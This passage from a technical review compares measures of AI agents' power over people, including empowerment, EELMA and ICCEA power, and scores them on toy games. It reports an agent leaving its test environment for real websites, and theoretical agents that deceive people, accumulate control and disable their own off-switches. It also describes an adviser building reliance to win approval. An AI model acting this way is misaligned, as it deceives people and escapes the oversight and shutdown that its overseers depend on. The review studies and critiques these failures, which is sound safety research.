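Yang and colleagues' algorithm treats the other agents as random movers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* models them more explicitly, as interference on a communication line. Each agent's actions are a signal sent to its own future state, and everyone else's actions add noise. In the simplest case, where an agent controls a single quantity, its empowerment is

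½ · log₂( 1 + signal / (background noise + interference) ).

With a signal of 3, background noise of 1 and no interference, the agent has ½ · log₂ 4 = 1 bit of empowerment. If another agent adds interference of 2, this falls to ½ · log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

Each agent divides a limited budget of effort among its possible actions to maximise its own empowerment, given what the others are doing. The method updates the agents in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium. To make this tractable, it approximates the game as linear around the path the game would follow if nobody acted.

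In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and acted to increase its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum down. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. When the right agent acted to increase the left agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left agent could get its pendulum upright with much less strength.

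The other experiments used a simulated flock. When each of 125 agents maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Without this control, the agents gradually aligned and lost most of their individual influence over their headings. In a flock of 100, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader moved against the rest, who aligned with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. Maximising only the leader's empowerment again lowered everyone else's, this time through the other agents' own actions.

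The model does not yet give a score for power over others, which is left to future work. Much of the necessary information is already available, because the model calculates how strongly each agent's actions affect every other agent's future. Removing one agent's interference and recalculating would show how much that agent reduces the others' empowerment, which is 0.5 bits in the example above. But the method represents deliberate control poorly, because it treats others' future actions as random variation around zero. It therefore cannot distinguish an agent that plans to push steadily in one direction from one that moves at random.

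### Empowerment of language-model agents

Counting final positions works on a small grid, but an agent that browses the web almost never observes exactly the same page of text twice. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed EELMA for such cases in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. EELMA converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers. It then trains two networks, one for the current moment and one for later observations, to match each moment with a later observation that followed it. The networks score each match once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information the action carries about the future.

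The later observation comes from a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, so no single horizon determines the result. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated directly, their rank correlation with the estimates was 0.80 to 0.94.

Song and colleagues expected effective empowerment to track an agent's general ability, and in many cases it did. They tested four older models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains, but only 0.39 when all the domains were pooled. That was still higher than the correlations for simpler measures of how varied the agent's behaviour was (−0.04 to 0.16).

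One exception was the shopping site, where empowerment had no clear relationship with reward, perhaps because the difficult part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Another was a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, where every model failed at least 93% of the time and the smaller models had higher empowerment scores. The smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as control.

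Qwen also scored surprisingly high on the simulated Reddit site, even though it did badly there. In 40% of its runs, it left the test environment and visited real websites. Song and colleagues consider the score inflated because those pages were unrelated to the task. The score was misleading as a measure of skill, but someone monitoring the agent for safety would want to know that it had reached the open internet.

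In a case study of this kind of use, the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.094. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure is an artefact of the approximation, but the gap was statistically significant. The method had no information about which actions were logins, so it could help find moments when an agent gains access that nobody thought to monitor.

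These scores measure an agent's power to act, not its power over others. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture an agent's indirect influence over others' beliefs, decisions and actions. If an agent with administrator access locked a colleague out, the agent's own score might not change. To measure the colleague's loss, researchers would have to calculate empowerment from the colleague's observations and actions, and compare the results with and without the agent's interference.

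## Counting the goals a person can still reach: ICCEA power

Empowerment assumes nothing about what people want, but it leaves out their mistakes and what they know about the agents around them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that includes both, called ICCEA power ("informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power). It is roughly the number of goals a person could reach, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. The measure is intended to let an AI agent pursue the objective of making people more powerful without having to guess their actual goals.

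### From goals to bits

The calculation for one person in one state has four steps:

1. Choose a set of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person ends up at home. No state in a goal may lead to another state in the same goal, so nobody can reach a goal twice. Every possible course of events must fulfil at least one goal.
2. For each goal, work out how the person would act. The person has fixed beliefs about other people and plans for the worst action that the AI agent has not ruled out. They act partly from habit. Otherwise they tend to choose the action that looks best, but they make mistakes.
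3. Work out the chance V(g) that a person who acts this way reaches goal g under the AI agent's actual policy. If the person discounts the future, goals that take longer count for less.
4. Raise each chance to a power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2. A person who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain then has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of outcomes, can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2, and so has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both people would have 1 bit.

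The reasons for these choices are mostly about the incentives they give the AI agent:

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Goals are events that happen or don't | Chances lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate a total by having enormous preferences |
| A sum over goals | Goals that a change leaves unaffected should not influence whether power rises or falls |
| An exponent above 1 | The AI agent gains by making outcomes more reliable |
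| A power function, V^ζ | A new risk that cuts every chance by the same proportion should not change what the AI agent does |
| A logarithm | Power over independent parts of life adds up, at least for fully rational people |

Because of the exponent, a person's score can rise without any gain in control. A person with no influence over four equally likely outcomes has log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If an AI agent took over and forced the same outcome every time, the person would still have no influence, but their score would rise to 0. The measure therefore combines control with predictability.

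*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) drops the name ICCEA and derives most of the formula from axioms. The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. One argument for choosing 2 is symmetry, because complete control over four outcomes then gives +2 bits and pure chance gives −2. But Heitzig and Potham now also require every state to fulfil some goal already, which rules out negative scores, so the symmetry appears only in examples that break this requirement.

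### Why commitments raise the score

Suppose an AI agent can perform task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them can press either of two buttons. For a fully rational person, the scores are:

| What the AI agent does | Chance of getting A if wanted | Chance of getting B if wanted | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commits to A for button 1 and B for button 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
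| Plans to respond in the same way but makes no commitment | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

In the last row, the AI agent would do what the person wanted, but the person doesn't know which button to press. The person plans for the worst, and both buttons look equally bad, so they press one at random. An AI agent that maximises the measure therefore tells the person what each button does and then acts as it said it would.

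Heitzig and Potham say they chose worst-case planning because ruling out some of the AI agent's actions can never make the worst remaining one worse, not because such planning is realistic. A commitment by the agent therefore can't lower the person's own estimate of their chances. It can still lower their actual power, for example if the agent commits to keeping a door locked that it would otherwise have opened for them. With one fully rational person, though, the best the agent can do is commit at the start to the policy it would otherwise have followed.

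The result depends on how often the person makes mistakes. If they press the right button with probability p, the labelled buttons give a sum of 2p², compared with 1 if the AI agent performs A. The buttons give the higher sum only if p is above about 0.71. An AI agent that expected the person to err 30% of the time would score higher by making the choice for them, even though the person would get what they wanted more often with the buttons.

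In the 2026 version, the AI agent uses whatever model of human behaviour its designers supply, rather than one in which the person plans for the worst. Heitzig and Potham prove a similar result about commitments for a fully rational person who thinks the AI agent might take any action it hasn't ruled out.

### An upper bound on empowerment

ICCEA power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice and each outcome is a separate goal. Let m(s) be the highest probability that any action gives outcome s, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes. ICCEA power is then log₂ Z. Dividing each m(s) by Z gives a probability distribution q. No action gives outcome s a probability above m(s), so the divergence of any action's outcome distribution from q is at most log₂ Z. Mutual information is the average divergence of these outcome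 distributions from their mean, and replacing the mean with q cannot lower this average. Empowerment is therefore at most log₂ Z.

The bound does not hold for ζ = 2. In the earlier example of a picker with two gates and a keeper who sometimes overrides the button with a coin toss, the scores are:

| How often the keeper overrides | Empowerment (bits) | ICCEA power, ζ = 1 | ICCEA power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
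| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With ζ = 2, the measure is an upper bound only on a reduced form of empowerment, which subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action. When actions are overridden half the time, this reduced empowerment is 0.19 − 0.81 = −0.62 bits. Even this bound can fail if the person makes mistakes, because empowerment assumes that the person uses the actions as well as possible. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar bounds hold over many steps.

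### Sharing power between people

An AI agent that serves several people needs a rule for combining their scores. Heitzig and Potham give it the reward

U = −( Σ 2^(−ξW) )^η,

where the sum is over people. They set ξ to 1 and η slightly above 1. With η = 1, the rewards for two people are:

| Power of each person (bits) | Total bits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | −1.25 |
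| 10 and 0 | 10 | −1.001 |

The AI agent prefers two people having 1 bit each to one having 2 bits and the other 0, although the totals match. It would also reject any trade that took one person from 1 bit to 0, however much the other gained, because a person with 0 bits already contributes −1. Heitzig and Potham intended this to protect a person's last binary choice, and they relate it to the idea of minimal individual rights.

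The protection is much weaker in larger groups. With three people, 1 bit each gives a reward of −1.5, while 3, 3 and 0 bits give −1.25, so the AI agent would take away one person's last choice to benefit the other two. Heitzig and Potham later proved that taking a person's last bit to benefit k others who have 1 bit each cannot raise the reward if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, that is one person. Protecting someone against a million others would require ξ to be about 20. The protection is stronger when the others already have a lot of power, because further gains to them add less to the reward. If each had 10 bits and ξ were 1, more than 512 of them would have to benefit.

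Setting η above 1 discourages the AI agent from trading power now for power later. For example, over two periods, the agent prefers one person having 1 bit and the other 2 bits in each period to both people having 1 bit in the first period and 2 bits in the second. With η = 1, it would be indifferent.

### What a maximising agent would do

Heitzig and Potham worked through nine situations, mostly with pen and paper, to find out what an AI agent with this objective would do. Several results are reassuring. The agent keeps to the side of the road that people expect, because collisions would reduce their power. It splits resources equally between two people unless additional resources bring rapidly increasing power. For example, if each person's power in bits is the square of their share, the agent gives everything to one person.

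The AI agent also asks for confirmation before it obeys a command. If the person is patient and errs 10% of the time, the agent asks twice under the 2025 calculation but only once under the 2026 calculation, which also counts the delay when everything goes well.

The result on menus is less convincing. An agent that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while this one stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is the person's level of rationality. Heitzig and Potham say that this avoids overwhelming people. But someone who picks the wrong one of two options about 5% of the time would get a menu of 19 and choose wrongly nearly half the time, even though their score would rise from 0.9 bits with two options to 2.4 bits with 19.

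Other behaviour is plainly unwelcome. In one example, two people each have one goal and must choose whether to cooperate or defect. The chances of reaching their goals are:

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. The AI agent therefore makes each believe, falsely, that the other will defect, so both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and η = 1, the agent's reward is about −3.6, compared with −10 if their beliefs are correct and one of them defects. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception, but they propose a penalty for false beliefs about others' behaviour.

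In another example, the AI agent opens a series of boxes full of switches. Each switch controls some part of the world, but fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The AI agent gives the person those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. The person's score rises with every box, while the AI agent gains control of more of the world than the person does. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped the switches the AI agent kept, the AI agent flips them.

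The AI agent will let a person have a pill that causes a permanent coma only if they are almost certain not to take it. In the worked example, the chance that they take it must be below about one in a million per step.

The AI agent may also prevent people from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham gave a person a pause button and a destroy button, both of which the agent could disable. It usually disabled the destroy button, since its destruction would permanently end its help. They concluded that it would disable the pause button only if the person had very little power without its help.

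Under the paper's assumptions, the AI agent seems to have reason to disable its pause button in more cases than the paper identifies. In the paper's example, the person's sum of squared chances is 100 with the AI agent's help, and being able to pause the agent adds 1. If the person would pause it on 1% of steps, the agent does better to disable the button whenever the sum without its help would be below about 49. The paper puts this threshold at about 1.

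The 2026 analysis also appears too optimistic. In its numerical example, the AI agent's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the pause button stays on if the person would press it on fewer than about 1 step in 11. But the calculation treats bits as numbers of goals. With the paper's own formula for bits, and with ξ and η both 1, the limit is about 1 step in 1,000.

### A locked door

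The only experiment in the two papers is a small gridworld with one person, one AI agent, a key and a locked door. The person wanted to reach a square behind the door but could not open it. The AI agent didn't know the person's goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that an AI agent can learn a useful sequence of actions from the measure alone, including getting out of the way. But the test was easy, since opening the door was the obvious way to give the person more options. The experiment did not compare the measure with empowerment or choice, and with only one person, it could not test the rule for sharing power. It also included none of the situations with unwelcome behaviour. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

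### What someone has to assume

Computing ICCEA power requires a model of how the world works, a set of goals and a model of how people make decisions. The choice of goals can greatly affect how much power a person appears to lose. Suppose a person can leave a room or stay and paint a wall in any of 16 colours. If each colour is a separate goal, locking the door reduces the person's power from log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits to 4 bits. If the only goals are leaving and staying, locking the door reduces their power from 1 bit to 0.

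Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every state a goal of its own, which removes the need to choose a separate list of goals. But the result then depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland Problem. In 2025 they had decided against using single states as goals, partly for this reason.

The equations can also have several solutions if agents can return to earlier states. Heitzig and Potham give an example with one person, one goal and two states, where the person could choose the better action with probability 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. All three are consistent with the same level of rationality, because a person who expects to choose well later has more reason to choose well now. An evaluator would need a rule for picking one solution before reporting a score.

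Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. They worry particularly about "wishful thinking", in which an AI agent's model of people becomes convenient rather than accurate. An agent that overestimated people's ability to use what it gave them could report that their power was rising when they had gained nothing.

### A hold on people that appears as their loss

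ICCEA power measures the person's power, so it reflects an AI agent's power over them only indirectly, when something the agent does or could do lowers the person's score. A storm or the person's own mistakes could also lower the score, so an evaluator has to change the agent's policy and recalculate the score to isolate the agent's contribution.

Suppose a person can stay at home or cross a bridge to an island, and the AI agent could raise the bridge but never does. If the AI agent gives up control of the bridge, the person can reach either goal for certain and has 1 bit of power. If the AI agent keeps control and the person plans for the worst, they expect crossing to fail, so they set out for the island only half the time when it is their goal. In this case, the sum is 1 + 1/4 and the person's power is 0.32 bits.

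The 2025 version therefore detects some power that the AI agent never uses, which effective empowerment can miss. But it does so only because it assumes worst-case planning, and the paper doesn't defend that assumption as realistic. In the 2026 version, a person who trusts the AI agent crosses every time, and apart from discounting, the score is the same whether or not the AI agent controls the bridge.

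A better test of leverage subtracts the person's score under the AI agent's most harmful policy from their score when the agent has given up control. The most harmful policy keeps the bridge always up, so the person can only stay at home and has 0 bits, and the agent's leverage is 1 bit. Starting from the 2025 score under the current policy would give a leverage of only 0.32 bits, because the person's caution has already lowered their score from 1 bit to 0.32.

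An AI agent that helps people a great deal can make them dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this by having the AI agent plan as if it had a small chance at every step of breaking down or starting to minimise people's power. The idea is similar to the adversary that sometimes takes control in Li and Dennis's work, but neither of the two papers on ICCEA power tests Heitzig and Potham's suggestion.

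## The same two games scored by every measure

The measures are hard to compare because each comes with its own environment. This section applies them all to the same two small games, which were invented for illustration, not taken from published experiments, and are simple enough to score by hand. In Gatekeeper, one agent decides whether another gets anything, but never uses this power to do harm. In Signaller, one agent influences another in every round, but only by giving it useful information.

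### Gatekeeper

A gatekeeper, K, opens or shuts a gate. At the same time, a second agent, W, picks one of the two rooms behind it. One of the rooms is W's goal, with either equally likely, and W earns 1 for reaching it. If K shuts the gate, W stays outside and earns 0. K earns 0 in every case. K always opens the gate and W always picks its goal room, so W earns 1.

- Resource share: K has none of the total reward of 1, so its share is 0.
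- Action influence: W chooses without seeing what K does, so a different action by K would not change W's choice. The influence is 0 bits.
- One-step adversarial power: W earns 1 if K follows its policy and 0 if K shuts the gate, so K's power over W is 1 − 0 = 1.
- POWER: with K's strategy fixed, W's best choice earns 1 whichever room it wants, so W's POWER is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.
- Option value: W can end up in two places. If K tossed a coin, there would be three, because W might also end up outside. Counting states therefore favours the unreliable keeper.
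- Empowerment: W's choice determines which of two rooms it ends up in, so its empowerment is 1 bit.
- Effective empowerment: W picks each room half the time, so this is also 1 bit. With a K that tossed a coin, W's choice would matter only half the time, and the score would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

If the random keeper is the reference policy, K appears to have given W half a bit of empowerment. This is true, but it doesn't show that K could take away the whole bit.

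For ICCEA power, W's possible goals are to end up in the left room, in the right room or outside. In the 2025 version, W plans for K to shut the gate, because that is the worst action K has not ruled out. Both rooms then seem unreachable, so even a fully rational W picks at random and gets the room it wants half the time. With an exponent of 2, W's power is log₂(¼ + ¼ + 0) = −1 bit. If K commits to opening the gate, W picks the right room every time and its power is log₂(1 + 1 + 0) = 1 bit.

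The score of −1 depends on a tie. If W thought there was even a 1% chance of finding the gate open, it would pick the room it wanted and score 1 bit without any commitment from K. The 2025 score also rewards certainty. If K always shut the gate, W would score log₂ 1 = 0 bits, more than it scores when K always opens the gate but makes no commitment.

The 2026 version avoids both problems here. Heitzig and Potham now require every state to fulfil some goal, so W has already fulfilled one by starting outside. If W heads for the room it wants and there is little discounting, W scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits when K opens the gate and 0 when K shuts it.

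### Signaller

An apple is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. A signaller, S, can see where it is, but W cannot. S points to a room, then W picks one and earns 1 if it finds the apple. S earns nothing. S always points to the correct room and W always follows, so W earns 1.

S's resource share is 0. Its action influence is 1 bit, because W goes left with probability 1 after S points left and with probability 0.5 on average, and 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Its one-step adversarial power is 1, because S could point to the wrong room and leave W with nothing.

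W sees the signal before choosing, so its POWER depends on the best plan for responding to signals. The best plan is to follow S, which earns 1. If S always lied, W's POWER would still be 1, because W could go to the other room every time. If S pointed at random, W's POWER would fall to 0.5, the lowest S can make it when W adapts.

W can reach both rooms whatever S does, so its option value stays at 2 and its empowerment at 1 bit. Its effective empowerment is also 1 bit, and would be the same if S pointed at random. The honest signal doubles W's return, from 0.5 to 1, without changing any of these three scores.

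For ICCEA power, let W's goals be to find the apple or to avoid it. In the 2025 version, a W that plans for the worst ignores the signal and achieves each goal half the time, so its power is −1 bit. If S commits to honest signals, W's power rises to 1 bit. In the 2026 version, a W that trusts S has about 1.58 bits, again counting the goal already met in its starting state.

### The hold that remains

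W can ignore S and still expect 0.5, but it cannot get past a shut gate. To measure this difference, we can subtract what W could still secure against a hostile co-player from what it earns now:

lasting hold = W's current return − max over W's policies of ( min over the co-player's policies of W's return ).

K's lasting hold is 1 − 0 = 1, and S's is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) builds on the second term of this formula, defining a person's power as the highest return they can guarantee whatever an AI adviser tells them.

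| Measure | Gatekeeper | Signaller |
|---|---|---|
| Resource share of K or S | 0 | 0 |
| Action influence of K or S | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One-step adversarial power of K or S | 1 | 1 |
| W's POWER | 1 | 1 |
| Places W can reach | 2 | 2 |
| W's empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| W's effective empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same with a random co-player | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| W's ICCEA power, 2025 version | −1 bit | −1 bit |
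| The same after a commitment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| W's ICCEA power, 2026 version | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Lasting hold | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the published measures, only action influence gives K and S different scores under their usual policies. It ranks S above K, even though K could make W lose twice as much as S could.

Oberman measures the loss against a different baseline, which is what the person could get with no adviser. W would earn 0.5 without S, so on this baseline S has no hold over a W that can ignore it. The lasting hold of 0.5 is the loss of a benefit that S provides. Both measures seem worth reporting, because the lasting hold shows how much W stands to lose if S changes its behaviour, and Oberman's baseline shows whether W could end up worse off for having met S.

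### Five tests

A measure of dangerous leverage should pass five tests:

- Unused power: it gives K a positive score even though K always opens the gate.
- Harmless influence: it gives zero when the influence cannot cost W anything.
- Units and descriptions: it gives the same result if the designer rescales the rewards or describes the same game with different states.
- Adaptation: it counts only the loss that remains after W has changed its own behaviour.
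- Second environment: it ranks K and S in the same order when incidental details of the games change.

### Unused power

One-step adversarial power passes this test because it includes what K could do. The 2025 version of ICCEA power also passes, but only because of the tie. W's score rises by 2 bits when K commits to opening the gate. Resource share and action influence are both zero for K.

Measures that compare an action with the agent's average behaviour also fail. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) compares a co-player's expected return with a default that averages over the influencing agent's states and actions. K always opens the gate, so the default equals the actual return and K scores 0, even though its lasting hold is larger than S's. Averaging over what S might have seen makes its signal useless, so the default is 0.5 and S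 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which matches its lasting hold.

POWER, option value and empowerment describe W, and all three are at their maximum while K leaves the gate open. They pass only when we compare these values with those W would have if K acted in the way that is worst for W. If K shuts the gate, W's POWER falls by 1, its reachable places fall from two to one, and its empowerment falls by 1 bit.

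### Harmless influence

Suppose both rooms in Signaller have an apple. W still goes wherever S points, so S's action influence is still 1 bit, but W would earn a reward of 1 in either room. One-step adversarial power is now 0, and nothing S does changes W's POWER, empowerment or ICCEA power. Only action influence and, in some cases, effective empowerment wrongly indicate that S has power over W. If S always pointed left, W would always go left and its effective empowerment would be zero, even though it would have lost no reward and could still go right.

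This variant also illustrates one of Oberman's four conditions for a measure of power in this setting, which is that it should reflect a person's ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes already are. With an apple in each room, W's POWER is 1 even though its choice doesn't affect its reward. The other conditions are that the measure does not depend on a distribution over goals; that it is zero when an adviser's messages have no effect and equals a direct agent's power when the person always complies; and that it can be subtracted to give a loss.

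Oberman concludes that POWER fails the conditions about goals and about making outcomes different, and that empowerment fails the condition about loss. The original Signaller game supports the conclusion about empowerment, because if S begins to point at random, W loses half its return but none of its empowerment.

### New units and new descriptions

If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, one-step adversarial power, POWER and the lasting hold all rise tenfold. Resource share and the measures in bits do not change. But if the designer gives K a fixed reward of 1, K's resource share rises from 0 to 0.5, although its control of the gate stays the same.

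Changing the description can be more serious, because it can reverse a result. Suppose a modeller knows nothing about W's goals and gives each of three outcomes (left room, right room, outside) an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. W's POWER is 2/3 when the gate is open, since W can choose the better room, and 1/2 when the gate is shut. K's power to shut W out now seems to be only 1/6, the difference between the two.

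Now suppose the modeller lists nine places where W could choose to wait if it finds the gate shut, but still treats each room as a single state. The scores become:

| Measure | Gate open | Gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| W's POWER with uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| W's empowerment | 1 bit | 3.17 bits |
| W's ICCEA power (2025) after K commits | 1 bit | 3.17 bits |

All three measures now imply that shutting the gate empowers W. This is a small example of Thorstad's Dreamland Problem, but here it has a simple remedy. In the game as described, W has to enter a room if the gate is open, so shutting the gate adds outcomes as well as removing some. If W may also stay outside when the gate is open, opening it only adds outcomes. Oberman points out that when one set of possible futures contains another, every monotone measure agrees on the direction of the change. With the extra choice, W's POWER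 is 0.92 with the gate open and 0.9 with it shut, and its empowerment is 3.46 bits with the gate open and 3.17 bits with it shut. Both now fall when the gate is shut, as they should, but the size of the loss still depends on how many waiting places the modeller lists.

Effective empowerment also depends on what the state includes. Yang and colleagues include people's goals. In Gatekeeper, the state would then determine which room W picks, so W's effective empowerment would be 0 whether K opened the gate every time or tossed a coin. K appears to give W half a bit only if the state leaves out W's goal. In Signaller, if the state includes the apple's location, W's effective empowerment is 0 with an honest S and 1 bit with a random one, so honest signals would appear to disempower W. The estimator Yang and colleagues used on their grids avoids this fault because it tries every action instead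 of relying on W's usual choice.

Action influence has a similar weakness. Jaques and colleagues average over the influencer's actions given what the listener observes. W doesn't know where the apple is, so S scores 1 bit. An evaluator who averaged given the apple's true location would get 0, because S would have only one possible signal. One-step adversarial power is more robust to such changes because it depends only on what W earns.

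### Victims that adapt

Li and Dennis's measure gives S a power of 1 because it assumes that W will follow a false signal. W loses only 0.5 if it knows that S has become hostile. Action influence and effective empowerment also depend on W's current policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may change their behaviour after repeated disempowerment, and say they kept the bystander's policy fixed to study the simplest case.

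POWER includes W's best response by definition, so it does not depend on W's habits. Option value and empowerment do not depend on them either, but they do not detect S's hold at all. ICCEA power depends on the model of the person. In the 2025 version, W responds to commitments but not to what K or S has actually done. The 2026 version can model how people adapt to an AI agent's past behaviour, but not how they adapt to a policy they have not yet observed.

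The assumption that W can simply ignore S may be too optimistic. Jaques and colleagues made the same assumption about their listeners. Oberman argues that the freedom to ignore advice applies to a single exchange rather than to a relationship. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later may no longer be able to find the way alone.

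Oberman represents this reliance by ε, the fraction of behaviour that follows the advice, which changes over time:

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades without such messages.

To apply this to Signaller, suppose W knows S has become hostile but still follows it out of habit in a fraction ε of rounds, and ignores the signal and guesses in the rest. S points to the wrong room every time, so W can secure only ½(1 − ε), and S's lasting hold is 1 − ½(1 − ε) = ½ + ½ε. The hold is 0.5 if W has no habit of following S, and 1, the value Li and Dennis's measure gives, if W always obeys. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ten rounds raise ε from 0 to 0.65 and the hold from 0.5 to 0.83.

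A cleverer W would go to the other room whenever it noticed that S was lying. S would then have to mix true and false signals, and its hold would stay at 0.5 until habit covered half of all rounds. Oberman leaves this response out of the main model and notes that the bounds therefore overstate the loss of someone who can use the messages this way. The model also assumes that people stay equally good at acting alone. If their skills fade with disuse, the real loss would be larger.

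Adaptation can therefore reduce an agent's hold or increase it, and the formula for lasting hold covers only the first case unless it includes ε. An evaluator would have to estimate ε by giving W some bad signals and counting how often W still follows them after having time to learn.

### A second environment

The last test has four rooms instead of two, and W has ten steps with no discounting. In Gatekeeper, W can try the gate at every step until it gets in. In Signaller, S points once, and W cannot leave the room it enters. As before, K always opens the gate and S is honest.

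K's lasting hold is still 1 because it could shut the gate at all ten steps. S's lasting hold rises to 0.75 because W would now have to guess among four rooms. In the table below, a "drop" is W's score when its co-player helps reliably minus W's score when the co-player harms it as much as possible. For ICCEA power, reliable help means that the co-player has made a commitment or that W trusts it.

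| Measure | K, original | S, original | K, second environment | S, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action influence (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One-step adversarial power | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in POWER | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Drop in places W can reach | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Drop in empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Drop in ICCEA power, 2025 (bits) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.68 |
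| Drop in ICCEA power, 2026 (bits) | 1.58 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.88 |
| Lasting hold | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

One-step adversarial power fails here as it did with the pump. W loses nothing if K shuts the gate for one step, so K's power falls to 0. S's power stays at 1 because one false signal can ruin W's only choice.

The 2025 version of ICCEA power ranks S above K with two rooms but K above S with four. With two rooms, W loses more bits from a useless signal than from a shut gate, because a shut gate leaves W outside with certainty, and the measure gives a higher score for certainty. With four rooms, a shut gate removes more goals, which raises K's score above S's. The 2026 version ranks K first in both environments.

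Compared with a random co-player, K raises W's effective empowerment by 0.5 bits in the original game but by only 0.002 bits in the second. Over ten steps, a random keeper will almost certainly open the gate at least once, so W gains hardly anything from a reliable one.

The drop in POWER matches the lasting hold in every column, but only because W's actual goals are known here. If W's goals were assumed instead, this measure would have the problem with waiting places described above.

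Some measures describe an environment more than any particular agent in it. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) proposes the Level of Influence, the expected effect of a co-player's behaviour on an agent's performance, as an intrinsic property of a scenario. The measure draws both agents' policies from a distribution. If K were equally likely to be a keeper that always opens the gate or one that always shuts it, W's return would depend entirely on which keeper it met. The Level of Influence would show the danger of the gate before anyone knew how K behaved, but it would give every keeper the same score.

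An agent's behaviour can also change with the length of the interaction. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser earns approval from its user and can give up a little approval now to build reliance that brings more approval later. The best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A low score from short test sessions could therefore be accurate but of little use for predicting behaviour in longer ones.

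### Results of the tests

| Measure | Unused power | Harmless influence | New units | New description | Adaptation | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource share | Fails | Passes | Partly | Passes | Fails | Always tied |
| Action influence | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Same order, S first |
| One-step adversarial power | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
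| Drop in POWER | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails with assumed goals | Passes | Passes |
| Drop in places or empowerment | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes, but misses S | Passes |
| Effective empowerment against a random co-player | Fails | Partly | Passes | Fails | Fails | Same order, but as help |
| Drop in ICCEA power, 2025 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Partly | Fails |
| Drop in ICCEA power, 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends on the model of W | Passes |
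| Lasting hold | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes if it includes habit | Passes |

Counting passes is a poor way to rank the measures. Lasting hold does well partly because it follows from the definition of dangerous leverage behind the tests. Calculating it also requires W's true rewards and a search over both agents' policies, which is trivial in these games but probably infeasible in most environments where the agents are neural networks. The games show only that these failures can happen, not how often they would happen with trained agents.

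### Studies that compare measures

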